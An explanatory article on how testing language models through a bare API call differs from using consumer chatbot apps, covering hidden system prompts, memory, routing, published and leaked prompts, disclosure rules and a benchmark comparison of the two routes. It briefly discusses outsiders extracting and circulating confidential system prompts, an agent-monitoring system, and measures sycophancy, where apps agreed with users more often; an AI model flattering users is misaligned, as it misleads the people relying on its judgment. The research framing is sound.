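# API Defaults and Consumer Chatbot Apps as Different Experimental Conditions

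## What surrounds the model in an API call and in a chatbot app

A large language model is a neural network that continues a given text one fragment at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies let the public use their models in two ways. Most people use a chatbot app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, in a browser or on a phone. Software developers mostly use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and get text back.

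Researchers mostly study models through the API, while the public uses chatbot apps. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers almost never run their tests in the chat interface. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users.

A researcher who sends one message through the API, writes no instructions and leaves every setting alone is testing the model in the *API default condition*, or with a "bare" call. Someone who types the same message into the company's own app is using the model in the *app condition*. In the app, the company usually places a *system prompt* ahead of the conversation, which contains instructions that the model receives and the user normally does not see. The app may also have *memory*, which feeds information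 from earlier conversations into new ones, and *tools*, functions such as web search or code execution that the model can call while it answers. *Routing* is the company's automatic choice of which model or setting handles a message. The underlying model is a *checkpoint*, one exact saved version of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Wang and colleagues use "model" for what the API reaches and "system" for the product that a company builds around it.

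### One message through nine layers

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues split the path from a message to its answer into nine layers, and note for each whether an outside researcher can hold it fixed, vary it, or do neither. The layers are easiest to follow with a single message, such as "My sister cancelled our holiday and I called her selfish. Was I wrong?"

The two routes barely differ at the first layer, input handling. A programmer making a bare API call writes a short block of structured text, in a format called JSON, containing the name of a model and this one message, and controls every character of it. The app's user types into a box, and the app may process the text before sending it on, though there is little to process in two plain sentences. Images are more complicated, even in the API. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), in September 2026 the company fixed an image-encoding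 fault that had degraded image understanding in two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and recommended that customers rerun any evaluations with image inputs.

In a chatbot app, the model or settings that produce the answer may depend on the user's subscription, any A/B test that includes the user (an experiment that gives different users different versions), and feature flags, which turn a function on for only some accounts. Two people who ask similar questions on the same afternoon could reach different variants and have no way to know. An API caller names the model in the request, which removes much of this uncertainty but not all. OpenAI, for instance, routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to a model named GPT-5.6 Sol.

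The two routes differ most in user context. In the bare call, the model receives the two sentences and nothing about the person who wrote them. A model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the software around it supplies the earlier turns. An old answer on OpenAI's developer forum, *Different output generated for same prompt in chat mode and API mode*, explained to a user of a much earlier model that ChatGPT passes recent conversation back to the model, while an API caller has to write the code to do so. In the app, the question about the sister may arrive with custom instructions ("I'm a nurse, be direct with me"), the earlier turns of the chat and, if memory is on, traces of other chats. If the user has complained about this sister for months, the model may in effect be answering a different question from the one on the screen.

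In *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), a blogger describes how he and a colleague each asked ChatGPT essentially the same question, whether a caller can make a model do more reasoning through OpenAI's API. The colleague's ChatGPT answered no, while the blogger's answered yes and named the method. He wonders whether wording, custom instructions or conversation history made the difference. The anecdote illustrates how these could matter but doesn't show that they did, because the two did not type identical words and models can give different answers even to identical input.

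A bare API call has no system prompt, while the app puts the company's instructions before the user's text. These instructions can set the tone of every reply, and a single line about how to handle personal conflicts would directly affect whether the user hears "yes, a bit" or "your feelings are valid". Companies vary in how much of them they publish, and outsiders also circulate copies that may be incomplete or out of date.

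Sampling settings affect how the software chooses each token, or fragment of text, in a reply. The model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the reply to the sister question has a 60% chance of opening with "Yes" and a 40% chance of opening with "No" (invented figures). At *T* = 0.5 the software in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 69% and 31%. As *T* approaches zero, the reply opens with "Yes" almost every time. Another setting, top-*p*, limits the choice to the most likely tokens, added in order of probability until their total reaches *p*. Reasoning settings control how much intermediate work the model does before the visible answer.

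In the app, the company picks all of these values, and the user can at most choose a mode, such as Fast or Thinking in Gemini. API callers can often set the values themselves. If a caller leaves out a parameter, the API uses the provider's default, as OpenAI explains on a help page, and that default may differ even from the one on the company's own test page for developers. Callers also have less control over some newer models. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, released through the API in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top-*p*.

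The sixth layer, serving, is the system that runs the model. It includes the scheduler, the batches in which computers process many requests at once, the caches that store repeated text, and the rate limits. A company may run its app and its API on separate clusters, or on the same hardware under different policies. These differences probably don't matter for most purposes, but they can affect the output. Computers round their intermediate results, and the rounding can depend on what else is in the batch, which can change the word the model picks when two are nearly tied. Wang and colleagues list serving as a layer they could neither observe nor test.

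Wang and colleagues call the next layer, the weights, a central limitation of their study. Comparing an app with an API requires the same checkpoint behind both, and companies do not generally reveal which checkpoint produced a given reply in the app. They therefore matched app models to API models as well as they could, using documentation, the labels in the apps and public release information. For "GPT 5.4 Thinking" in ChatGPT, they used an API model whose identifier ends in a date, 2026-03-05. For "GPT 5.3 Instant", they had only an identifier that ends in "chat-latest".

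Some API model identifiers are aliases, and the snapshot an alias points to can change. OpenAI's general "chat-latest" alias pointed in June 2026 to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, and by October to the newest model for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. A researcher who called it in both months got two different snapshots, and OpenAI states that it will keep updating the snapshot. The alias brings the model weights used in the API closer to those in the app, but the caller still has to supply anything that belongs to the other layers.

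Tools matter less for a family quarrel than for a question about the news, though an app with web search might well look up the airline's refund rules. A model called through the API has no tools unless the caller provides them, while an app may start them automatically, and the user cannot always prevent it. Wang and colleagues could switch tools off in ChatGPT and Claude but found no way to disable web search in Gemini, so they began every question with a request not to search.

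The last step is output processing. The API returns a raw response object for the caller's software to unpack, while the app turns the reply into formatted text with headings, citations and buttons, and may also filter it. The API can have its own checks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors supported requests in which the model works as an agent, and the monitor can trigger an alert or stop the conversation for review, though a one-line question about a sister is very unlikely to set it off.

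### Who can see each layer, and who can change it

The company that runs both routes can see and alter nearly everything described so far. Everyone else has a partial view.

| Layer | API caller sees | API caller can change | App user sees | App user can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input handling | the exact request | all of the request | the text box | the words typed |
| Account and routing | the model requested | which model to request | the plan and a model label | the plan, sometimes the model |
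| User context | everything supplied | everything supplied | custom instructions, past chats | the same, plus memory on or off |
| Provider instructions | the caller's own system prompt | the caller's own system prompt | only what someone has published | nothing |
| Sampling and reasoning | documented parameters | whichever ones the provider exposes | a mode label | the mode |
| Serving | service tier, error codes | the service tier | delays and usage limits | little or nothing |
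| Weights | an identifier | the identifier | a product name | the product, where there is a choice |
| Tools | the tools supplied | which tools to supply | citations and other traces | some on/off switches |
| Output processing | the response object | what happens after delivery | the finished page | little or nothing |

*Caught in the Cascade*, an April 2025 paper by Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh, argues that audits of language models tend to examine either the underlying model or the finished application. Some auditors run controlled experiments on the model to measure its abilities, biases or safety. Others test an application from outside and usually treat the model inside it as a black box. According to the paper, hardly anyone studies how the components between the two, namely memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and safety filters, act together, a gap its subtitle calls "missing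 the middle".

Neumann and Singh give the example of an imaginary mental health chatbot. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and the memory component retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights at work. The chatbot's therapeutic guidelines then bring in a workplace counselling protocol, and a safety filter combines those signals with its own risk rules and escalates the case as possible burnout. An audit of the model would find that it recognises distress, and an audit of the application would record the escalation, but neither would reveal that three components acting in sequence had turned a passing remark into a priority case. Neumann and Singh say the escalation might be proper, but they are concerned that nobody could trace it.

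The layers are also ranked. OpenAI's published "chain of command" puts the company's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's above a user's. A company instruction to be gentle could therefore override the nurse's request for directness, and the nurse would see only a gentle reply.

In the later paper *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) sort components' effects into five kinds. Components can add information or abilities (search, for example), change how the model behaves (a system prompt), bring in facts about the user (memory), suppress something (a filter) or alter the presentation (formatting rules). These kinds cover perhaps half of the nine layers. Routing, caching and rate limits fall outside them, and Neumann and Singh list these as further effects that a full audit would have to include. They also argue that testing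 each component separately is not enough, because components can amplify or cancel one another's effects.

One part of their argument needs adjusting for consumer apps. They emphasise that typically no single party can observe a whole system, and they have in mind chains in which one firm supplies the model, another hosts it and a third builds the product. With ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a single company supplies nearly every layer and could, in principle, vary the layers one by one and publish the results. Mostly it is outsiders who can't observe the whole system, so filling in the missing middle for the apps depends largely on what the companies choose to open up.

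### Why researchers use the API anyway

Cost and scale explain much of why researchers test models through the API. Wang and colleagues started from six common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with 28,659 items in total. At 200 input and 200 output tokens per item, running every item once costs about $3.40 with GPT-6 Luna and about $69 with GPT-6 Sol at OpenAI's September 2026 prices, not counting any long reasoning. A script can send the requests in parallel, largely unattended.

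An app offers nothing comparable, so Wang and colleagues opened eleven paid accounts across the three companies and wrote software to operate the websites through a browser. They started every trial with a clean browser profile, opened a new chat window for every question, and limited themselves to 150 questions per three hours, partly to avoid triggering the sites' bot detection. At that rate, a single stream of questions would need about 24 days to get through the 28,659 items once. They cut the set to 858 of its most informative items, added samples from three other tests, and still spent from early March to late May 2026 collecting data. The companies' terms of service may also forbid this automation, which is a deterrent for a university.

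The API appeals to researchers because it gives them control. They can change one word of the system prompt, keep everything else in the request the same and see what happens. The reply comes back as plain text that a scoring program can read, with no buttons or citations to strip out. A dated model identifier also lets other researchers repeat the work on the same version, at least until the company retires it. Repeated runs can still score differently, because, as the research institute Epoch AI warns in *Why benchmarking is hard*, many choices along the way can change a score, including the choice of API provider.

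API calls are enough for a researcher studying the API, but a finding about "ChatGPT" that rests on them alone makes two assumptions. The first is that the same checkpoint answers on both routes, a claim that Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) qualify with "ostensibly" in *Dual Standards*. The second is that the layers the API leaves out do not affect the behaviour in question. This might be fairly safe for grade-school arithmetic, but it looks much shakier for "Was I wrong?", where tone, personal history and company policy on emotional topics could all alter the reply. A researcher who only wants to rank models can make a weaker assumption, that the extra layers move every model's score by the same amount. All of these assumptions need to be tested by measurement, and Wang and colleagues found that scores often differ between the API and the apps.

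### Context validity

Psychologists have long had a similar problem, since people may behave differently in a laboratory and at home. They usually call it ecological validity. Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, defines the term as the degree to which a research context indicates, or generalises to, real-world environments. He traces it to Egon Brunswik, who in the 1940s used it more narrowly for the correlation between a sensory cue and the object in the world it stands for.

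In a 2001 paper, Schmuckler proposed judging a study's ecological validity separately for its setting, its stimuli and the responses it measures. A study can do well on one and badly on another. Wang and colleagues adapt these dimensions to language models as content (what goes into the model), task (what the model has to do) and context (where the exchange takes place). They use *context validity* to mean whether measurements from one evaluation environment hold in another. Psychologists use the term in much the same way. *That's just typical!*, a study of how couples talk about stress, applies it to whether the laboratory situation carries over to the home.

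For the quarrel with the sister, this means keeping the wording and scoring the same and changing only the route. But the dimensions are not fully separate. When memory is on, the app adds old conversations to the text the model processes, so what the user sees as a change of setting is a change of input for the model. Wang and colleagues count all such hidden additions as context, which makes sense for testing whether API results transfer but is less helpful for finding out why they don't.

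Schmuckler warns that researchers treat ecological validity as a box to tick for their own work or a way to attack other people's. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that the popular concept is ill-formed, and that researchers should specify the particular context that interests them instead of appealing to the "real world". That advice suits chatbots well, because the API and the app are both real settings. A firm that builds a customer service product on the API is working in the first of these, though it will normally have written a system prompt, so a bare API call may represent its product poorly too.

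"The app" also needs a precise description. Wang and colleagues used new accounts on paid plans, turned off memory and chat history, and disabled tools where they could. This was the right design for separating the effects of the hidden layers the company adds from those of the user's own history. Their app condition therefore represents a new user's first question on one subscription plan in the spring of 2026. Someone who has been telling ChatGPT about their sister for two years is in a different context.

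## What developers disclose about the two configurations

Companies disclose more about their apps' system prompts than about most of the other hidden layers, though some publish nothing. A company's documents are first-hand evidence of what it says it has configured, but weaker evidence of what reaches the model in a particular chat, because the company chooses what to include and outsiders can rarely check the rest.

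### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. The first prompts, all dated 12 July 2024, covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VentureBeat reported that Alex Albert of Anthropic promised on X that the company would log later changes. In *Anthropic Release Notes*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noticed an instruction that Claude must always behave as if it could not recognise faces. The published prompts do not apply to the API, so he wondered whether the same models might be better with faces there.

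Anthropic says on its index page, *System prompts*, that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Another copy of the index page lacks this caveat, so a researcher who relied on it could easily have mistaken the published text for the whole prompt. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic also does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding tool, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

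The prompt for Claude Opus 5 is a current example. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page with the prompt in English, has entries for 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The newest is roughly 27,000 characters, or more than 4,000 words, up from about 22,000 characters in July. Its sections cover Anthropic's products, refusals, child safety, legal, financial and medical questions, tone and formatting, users' wellbeing, political even-handedness, Claude's own mistakes, and the date after which its knowledge is unreliable. The app's software fills in the current date near the end.

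Many of these instructions would apply to the question about the sister and the cancelled holiday. Anthropic asks for a warm tone, short answers, a willingness to push back and no more than one question per reply. If a user demands a one-word verdict on a complex or contested issue, Claude may decline to give one and explain why. A bare API call includes none of this text, though the model's training may lead it to do some of the same things.

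The dated entries also show that the app condition can change quickly while the model's name stays the same. Between the July and October entries, Anthropic added a section on children's medicines. If a parent asks for a dose and web search is unavailable, Claude should not give a number from memory and should point to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic also told Claude to avoid "reflective listening" (repeating a person's feelings back to them) where it would make a bad experience worse. In the November entry, Anthropic added that Claude may name a candidate who fits the user's stated views but should not fill in the ballot. A study of medical or political advice in the Claude app would therefore need to record the date of every reply, because the name "Claude Opus 5" covers at least three sets of instructions.

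Anthropic also revises the prompts of older models. Willison (2025) recorded that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a line about rude users to the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the same line appears in the Opus 4.5 prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover changes to the API and refer readers elsewhere for changes to the apps, so someone who follows only those notes could miss all of these revisions.

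Prompts also differ between models. Willison found that the September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has a long new section forbidding it to reproduce song lyrics or draw known characters. The Opus 5 prompt has no such section, even in its November entry. If Fable refused to write out a chorus in the app and Opus complied, the cause might be the instructions, the weights or both.

Willison's tests of the Fable prompt give some evidence that the app uses the published text. In one of the prompt's examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic and offers a comet-tailed, skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed the same request into the app, it offered the axolotl in nearly the same words, which seems unlikely to have happened by chance.

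The published text is incomplete. The Opus 5 entry for November contains no tool definitions, which tell a model what functions it can call and how. It names six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send to Claude during a chat, including one that the company appends to the user's message in long conversations, but does not give their wording. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation, which the published prompt no longer mentioned, the model gave detailed rules for doing so. According to its reply, these rules came from additional blocks of text that are included depending on which features are on, and that also cover memory, past chats, web search and file creation. A model can be wrong about its own input, so the reply is weak evidence for the exact wording, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it leaves other versions unpublished.

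Someone who pasted the published prompt into an API call would be copying one version of the core text, without the tool descriptions, reminders or memory. This could still be a large improvement on a bare call. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai system prompt than through the API without a system prompt. This is the company's evaluation of its own product, but it also admits that a safety result from the bare API may not hold for the app.

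The Opus 5 prompt also discloses that a user who has selected one of the Fable models may get an answer from Opus 5, because Anthropic's safeguards redirect queries on some topics. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The topics include cybersecurity, so the share could be far higher in a study that asks mainly about hacking.

### xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta

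In *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that as of November 2025 Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. It also found no disclosure by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

xAI keeps its prompts in a public repository on GitHub, which it began after unauthorised prompt changes had caused incidents. According to the institute, the files cover the Grok chatbot on its own website and on X, the automated Grok account on X, and a feature that explains posts. They are templates with slots for changing details, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing of the repository, describes them. Because GitHub keeps a history of every change, a reader can see, for example, that xAI edited one Grok prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025.

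xAI's repository of Grok prompts may be out of date or incomplete. Willison searched its history for a sentence that xAI had blamed for a Grok failure that month, didn't find it, and concluded that xAI was updating the files by hand. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its user-facing chat systems. This seems to conflict with the institute's finding, unless he no longer counted xAI's repository as a current record or did not count xAI as a major lab. Researchers should check when a Grok file was last changed before treating it as the live prompt.

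OpenAI publishes instructions for Codex, its coding tool, and Willison quoted the set for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It publishes no counterpart for ChatGPT.

| Company | System prompt of the chat app | Main gap for a researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | published since August 2024, with dated entries for each model | one version per current model, without tool descriptions |
| xAI | published on GitHub as templates | manual updates and at least one missing passage |
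| OpenAI | unpublished, though instructions for Codex are public | only circulated copies for ChatGPT |
| Google | unpublished | only circulated copies for Gemini |
| Meta | unpublished | no official text to check a copy against |

### How far to trust a circulated copy

People who obtain the hidden prompts of other products share them on GitHub and elsewhere. One collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, contains what it describes as the complete system message of GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and the full instructions of Gemini 3 Pro. Some analysts start from a copy even when the company publishes its own text. For example, *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) links to a copy on GitHub.

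For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts, the best available picture of the prompts in circulation. Only 32 came from official sources. Of the rest, 1,107 were instructions for single-purpose custom chatbots, such as a German teacher for beginners, and 170 were prompts for general products and tools, mostly from companies that keep them confidential. Neumann and colleagues took these from the most popular GitHub repositories on the subject, each with at least 5,000 stars, the site's equivalent of a "like".

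Neumann and colleagues checked prompts from open-source projects against the projects' code where they could, and included eleven verified ones in a close reading of 41 prompts. ChatGPT and Gemini have no public code to check against. When removing duplicates, the researchers started with the most popular repositories. That is a sensible rule for a survey, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting copies is right, because stars measure how many people found a repository interesting, which is at best loosely related to whether a copy is accurate.

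Neumann and colleagues also had to clean the texts. Some copies contained version numbers, timestamps or details of the person who had obtained them, such as a username and a city. A copy may therefore record one account's session on one day, with that user's plan, location and features mixed into the company's text. They say they aimed to categorise content rather than assess exact phrasing, so removing these details did no harm to their study. But someone rebuilding an app from the API needs the exact phrasing and has to know which lines are the same for all users.

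A circulated copy of a system prompt is probably good evidence that a company gives instructions on some topic, particularly if independent copies agree. It is much weaker evidence that a specific sentence was in force on a specific date, and weaker still that no other instructions were. For Claude, researchers can estimate the error by comparing circulated copies with Anthropic's published text, but this would test only the core prompt. There is no official text to compare with the tool and memory blocks, which make a copy more interesting than the official version.

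### What an API call contains when the caller adds nothing

Many researchers describe the API default condition as the model "without a system prompt". The caller hasn't written one, but the model may still receive other text. The Future of Life Institute's list of xAI's files includes prefix prompts that xAI injects for Grok models served through the API. A researcher who compares "bare Grok" with "Grok in the app" is therefore comparing two sets of company instructions, though the API set is presumably much shorter.

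According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when a caller supplies tools, Anthropic automatically adds a special system prompt that enables their use and charges for its tokens. In August 2025, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 received a short block of text in API calls that had no system prompt. The text gave the current date and advised the model to use little formatting. These developers' reports rely on the model's own output, so they deserve the same caution as circulated app prompts.

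Providers can also change a setting without adding any text. When DeepSeek released an updated version of its V3 model in March 2025, it explained that its app ran at a temperature of 0.3, while many API callers left the temperature at 1. DeepSeek therefore converted the API value before using it. For values up to 1, the temperature the model ran at was

*T*(model) = 0.3 × *T*(API).

A caller who requested a temperature of 1 got 0.3. If the reply to the sister question would open with "Yes" 60% of the time at a true temperature of 1, it would do so about 79% of the time at 0.3. In this case the hidden conversion brought the API closer to the app. Few callers would have guessed this from their own code.

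Researchers who run open models on their own computers can inspect everything, but they too can get a system prompt they didn't write. An open model comes with a *chat template*, a small program that turns a list of messages into the single run of text the model reads. If the list has no system message, the template determines what goes in its place. Alibaba's template for Qwen2.5 inserts two sentences that give the model's name and maker and describe it as a helpful assistant, while the template for the later Qwen3 has no such default. Meta's template for Llama 3.1 adds a system block that gives the knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and today's date as 26 July 2024, unless the caller changes the date. OpenAI's template for its open model gpt-oss begins with a statement that the model is ChatGPT, followed by a knowledge cutoff, the date and a level of reasoning effort.

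The line "you are a helpful assistant" may make no difference to an arithmetic score, but it could matter more in a study of personality or of how a model describes itself. A comparison of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 "without a system prompt" would be testing one model with a stated identity and one without. Researchers can avoid the problem by printing and reporting the final text that goes into the model, but users of a closed API can't do this.

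### What the model should assume

Developers also train their models to interpret the absence of a system prompt. Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should think and behave. Its January 2026 version says that if there is no prompt from an operator (a business or individual that builds on Claude), Claude is probably being accessed through the API and should act as a good general collaborator for API users.

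Under this guidance, an empty system prompt is a clue about who is asking, so the bare question about the sister should look to Claude like a message from someone testing or building something. In the app, the system prompt identifies the setting as a chat interface and adds pages of advice about people in distress. If the training worked as intended, the two routes could produce different answers even to a question the app prompt doesn't cover. However, the constitution only describes what Anthropic wants, and experiments are needed to show how strongly Claude acts on the clue.

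OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of intended behaviour, has fixed rules at the top of the chain of command and, below them, a larger group of defaults that the model should follow until someone with the authority to change them does so. An API call without a system prompt should therefore get both the fixed rules and the defaults. The defaults are also meant for ChatGPT, but OpenAI's hidden instructions and the user's settings may modify them there. A study of the bare API could be a reasonable test of whether a model follows the defaults, but still miss how OpenAI has adjusted them in ChatGPT.

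### Two endpoints, one model

OpenAI offers more than one *endpoint*, an address to which software sends requests. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* describes an unexpected difference that a group of safety researchers found soon after the company introduced its Responses API alongside the older Chat Completions API. They had *fine-tuned* a model, which means training it further on their own examples, to write ungrammatically. On OpenAI's test page, the fine-tuning seemed to have failed. The page had switched to the new endpoint, where about 10% of the model's answers contained grammatical errors, compared with almost 90% through the old endpoint.

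That was their most extreme case. With models fine-tuned to misbehave, they found no clear overall difference in how badly the models behaved, though answers to certain prompts differed consistently. The researchers ran these comparisons at a temperature of 0 and say they got the same answers every time, so chance is unlikely to explain those differences.

They guess that the two endpoints label the user's text differently internally. A model that learned a behavior next to one label may not show it next to another. They stress that only OpenAI knows the cause, and they suspected that the problem was limited to fine-tuned models. However, a commenter reported something similar with an unmodified model, GPT-4o mini. Given the same prompt, it returned a bare rejection through Responses and a rejection with detailed reasoning through Chat Completions, as if Responses had ignored the system prompt.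 The commenter saw this only on some prompts and gave no counts.

The report concerns models from 2025, and OpenAI may since have changed how either endpoint formats a request. The report is still a good reason for a study to name its endpoint, model and date, because results obtained "through the API" can differ as much as 10% and 90%, at least for fine-tuned models.

### The chat-latest endpoints

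The "chat-latest" models are the closest thing OpenAI has to an official link between the app and the API. The company introduced "chatgpt-4o-latest" in August 2024 and described it as tracking the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A year later, it described "gpt-5-chat-latest" in its documentation as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot then used in ChatGPT. It recommended the ordinary GPT-5 for most API work and suggested the chat model for testing its latest improvements for chat.

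OpenAI's claim covers only the weights, and a bare API call to one of these models still lacks everything else that ChatGPT adds. If OpenAI tuned the snapshot to work with ChatGPT's instructions, a bare call also runs it under conditions that no ChatGPT user encounters.

OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API in February 2026, so nobody can now repeat a study that used it. The general "chat-latest" alias was still in OpenAI's documentation in October 2026, but it now follows the model for paying subscribers, which may differ from the one free users get.

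### What users want and what the rules require

Besides collecting prompts, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about them online, using real examples from Anthropic and xAI. About 89% wanted some transparency, including the 21% who said it depended on the situation. The complete prompt was the most popular form of disclosure, at 27% of choices, ahead of a summary at 23%. However, 73% of participants accepted that publication could create security risks.

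The participants were not typical of the public. On average they rated their knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100, 44% used it at least daily, and only 12% had been unaware that system prompts exist. People who have just read about hidden instructions may also be keener than usual to see them. Even so, the split over the form of disclosure matters for research. A summary might satisfy many users, but rebuilding the app condition requires the exact system prompt and its date.

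Neumann and colleagues write that some jurisdictions require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance. The rules in the United States and the European Union fall well short of requiring public disclosure. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, guidance for agencies must let vendors comply by disclosing any ideological judgments in a model, for instance by sharing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance of December 2025 tells agencies to obtain, at a minimum, an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. Vendors make all these disclosures to the purchasing agency, which may be buying a different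 configuration from the consumer app.

The EU comes closer with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which asks signatories to specify in a Model Report how they intend a model to operate. The list of contents in Measure 7.1, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, ends with "providing the system prompt". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed its safety chapter, and Meta declined. But the code is voluntary, and signatories send the report to the EU's AI Office without having to publish the prompt. The measure also refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, which fits poorly with companies that run several versions at once and change them every few weeks.

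California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The report must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the law does not list the system prompt as a required item.

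## Benchmarks run through the API and the app side by side

Company documents describe some of the differences between an app and a bare API call, but not how much they matter. The most direct way to find out is to send the same questions through both and compare the scores, as Wang and colleagues did in an audit that appeared in September 2026. To their knowledge, it is the first large controlled study of whether benchmark results carry over from the API to chatbot apps.

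They tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Each system answered every question five times through the API and five times through the app, between 6 March and 24 May 2026.

| Test | What the model has to do | Items used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | answer science exam questions | 145 |
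| GSM8K | solve school maths word problems | 237 |
| HellaSwag | choose the most sensible continuation of a short scene | 93 |
| MMLU | answer multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects | 96 |
| TruthfulQA | answer questions that invite common misconceptions | 154 |
| WinoGrande | fill a blank in a sentence with one of two candidates | 133 |
| BBQ | answer questions about people without relying on stereotypes | 200 |
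| AA-Omniscience | answer expert-level factual questions in free text | 200 |
| AITA | judge who is at fault in a personal conflict | 100 pairs |

The first six tests measure general ability. Leading models get nearly everything right on most of them through the API, so any drop in the app is easy to see. BBQ measures bias, AA-Omniscience measures factual reliability, and AITA measures sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the merits). An app's instructions and filters could plausibly change these behaviors.

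### Keeping everything else the same

API and app scores can differ for many reasons besides the route, such as a company updating the model between the two runs. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues selected the model, opened a fresh chat or request and loaded the question in every browser session and API program, then submitted it everywhere within seconds. They also spread the five trials across several accounts on the same plan and sent everything from one network.

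The software typed its questions into the chat box rather than pasting them, because one of the apps turned long pasted text into a file attachment. The Gemini app needed a request not to search the web, so Gemini's API calls included the same request to keep the wording identical.

Wang and colleagues stripped the app's replies down to plain text and scored them with the same software as the API's replies. For multiple-choice tests, the software extracted the chosen letter both by pattern matching and with a small model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also graded the free-text answers. This process scored 99.9% of about 102,000 replies.

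One of the researchers then reviewed 1,280 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the software on 17. The software had marked nearly all of the 1,280 wrong or couldn't read them, so the review could catch correct answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked correct. This limitation matters little for multiple-choice tests, where a letter is either right or wrong, but it matters more for AA-Omniscience, where a model had to judge free text.

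### The average gap

Wang and colleagues estimated the average gap with a regression, a statistical model that splits an outcome into separate contributions. Each reply counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The regression treats the chance of a correct reply as a sum:

chance = base + *β* × route + test + (test's own gap) × route + system + item

Here "route" is 1 for the API and 0 for the app. The terms for the test, the system and the item account for differences in difficulty between tests and questions, and in performance between systems. *β* is the API's average advantage over the app in percentage points, and "test's own gap" lets that advantage vary from test to test.

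The estimate of *β* was 3.4 points in the API's favour, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 5.58. The interval is wide because the gap varies a lot between tests, and the regression treats the nine tests as a sample of many possible ones. Wang and colleagues also ran a bootstrap that resampled the questions but kept the tests and systems fixed. It gave 3.19 points, with an interval of 2.81 to 3.58. So there is very little doubt about a gap on these nine tests, but a tenth test could easily have a gap of 1 point or 6.

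| Test | API score (%) | App score (%) | Difference (points) | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 | 0.50 |
| BBQ | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 | 0.96 |
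| AITA | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 | 0.50 |

The sycophancy test, AITA, accounts for more than a third of the overall gap. The unweighted average gap across the other eight tests is about 2.3 points.

All seven systems scored lower in the app. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking, at 1.9 points, and largest for GPT 5.4 Thinking, at 4.6. GPT 5.3 Instant and Claude Opus 4.6 both lost 2.4 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 3.7 and Gemini 3 Flash Fast lost 4.3.

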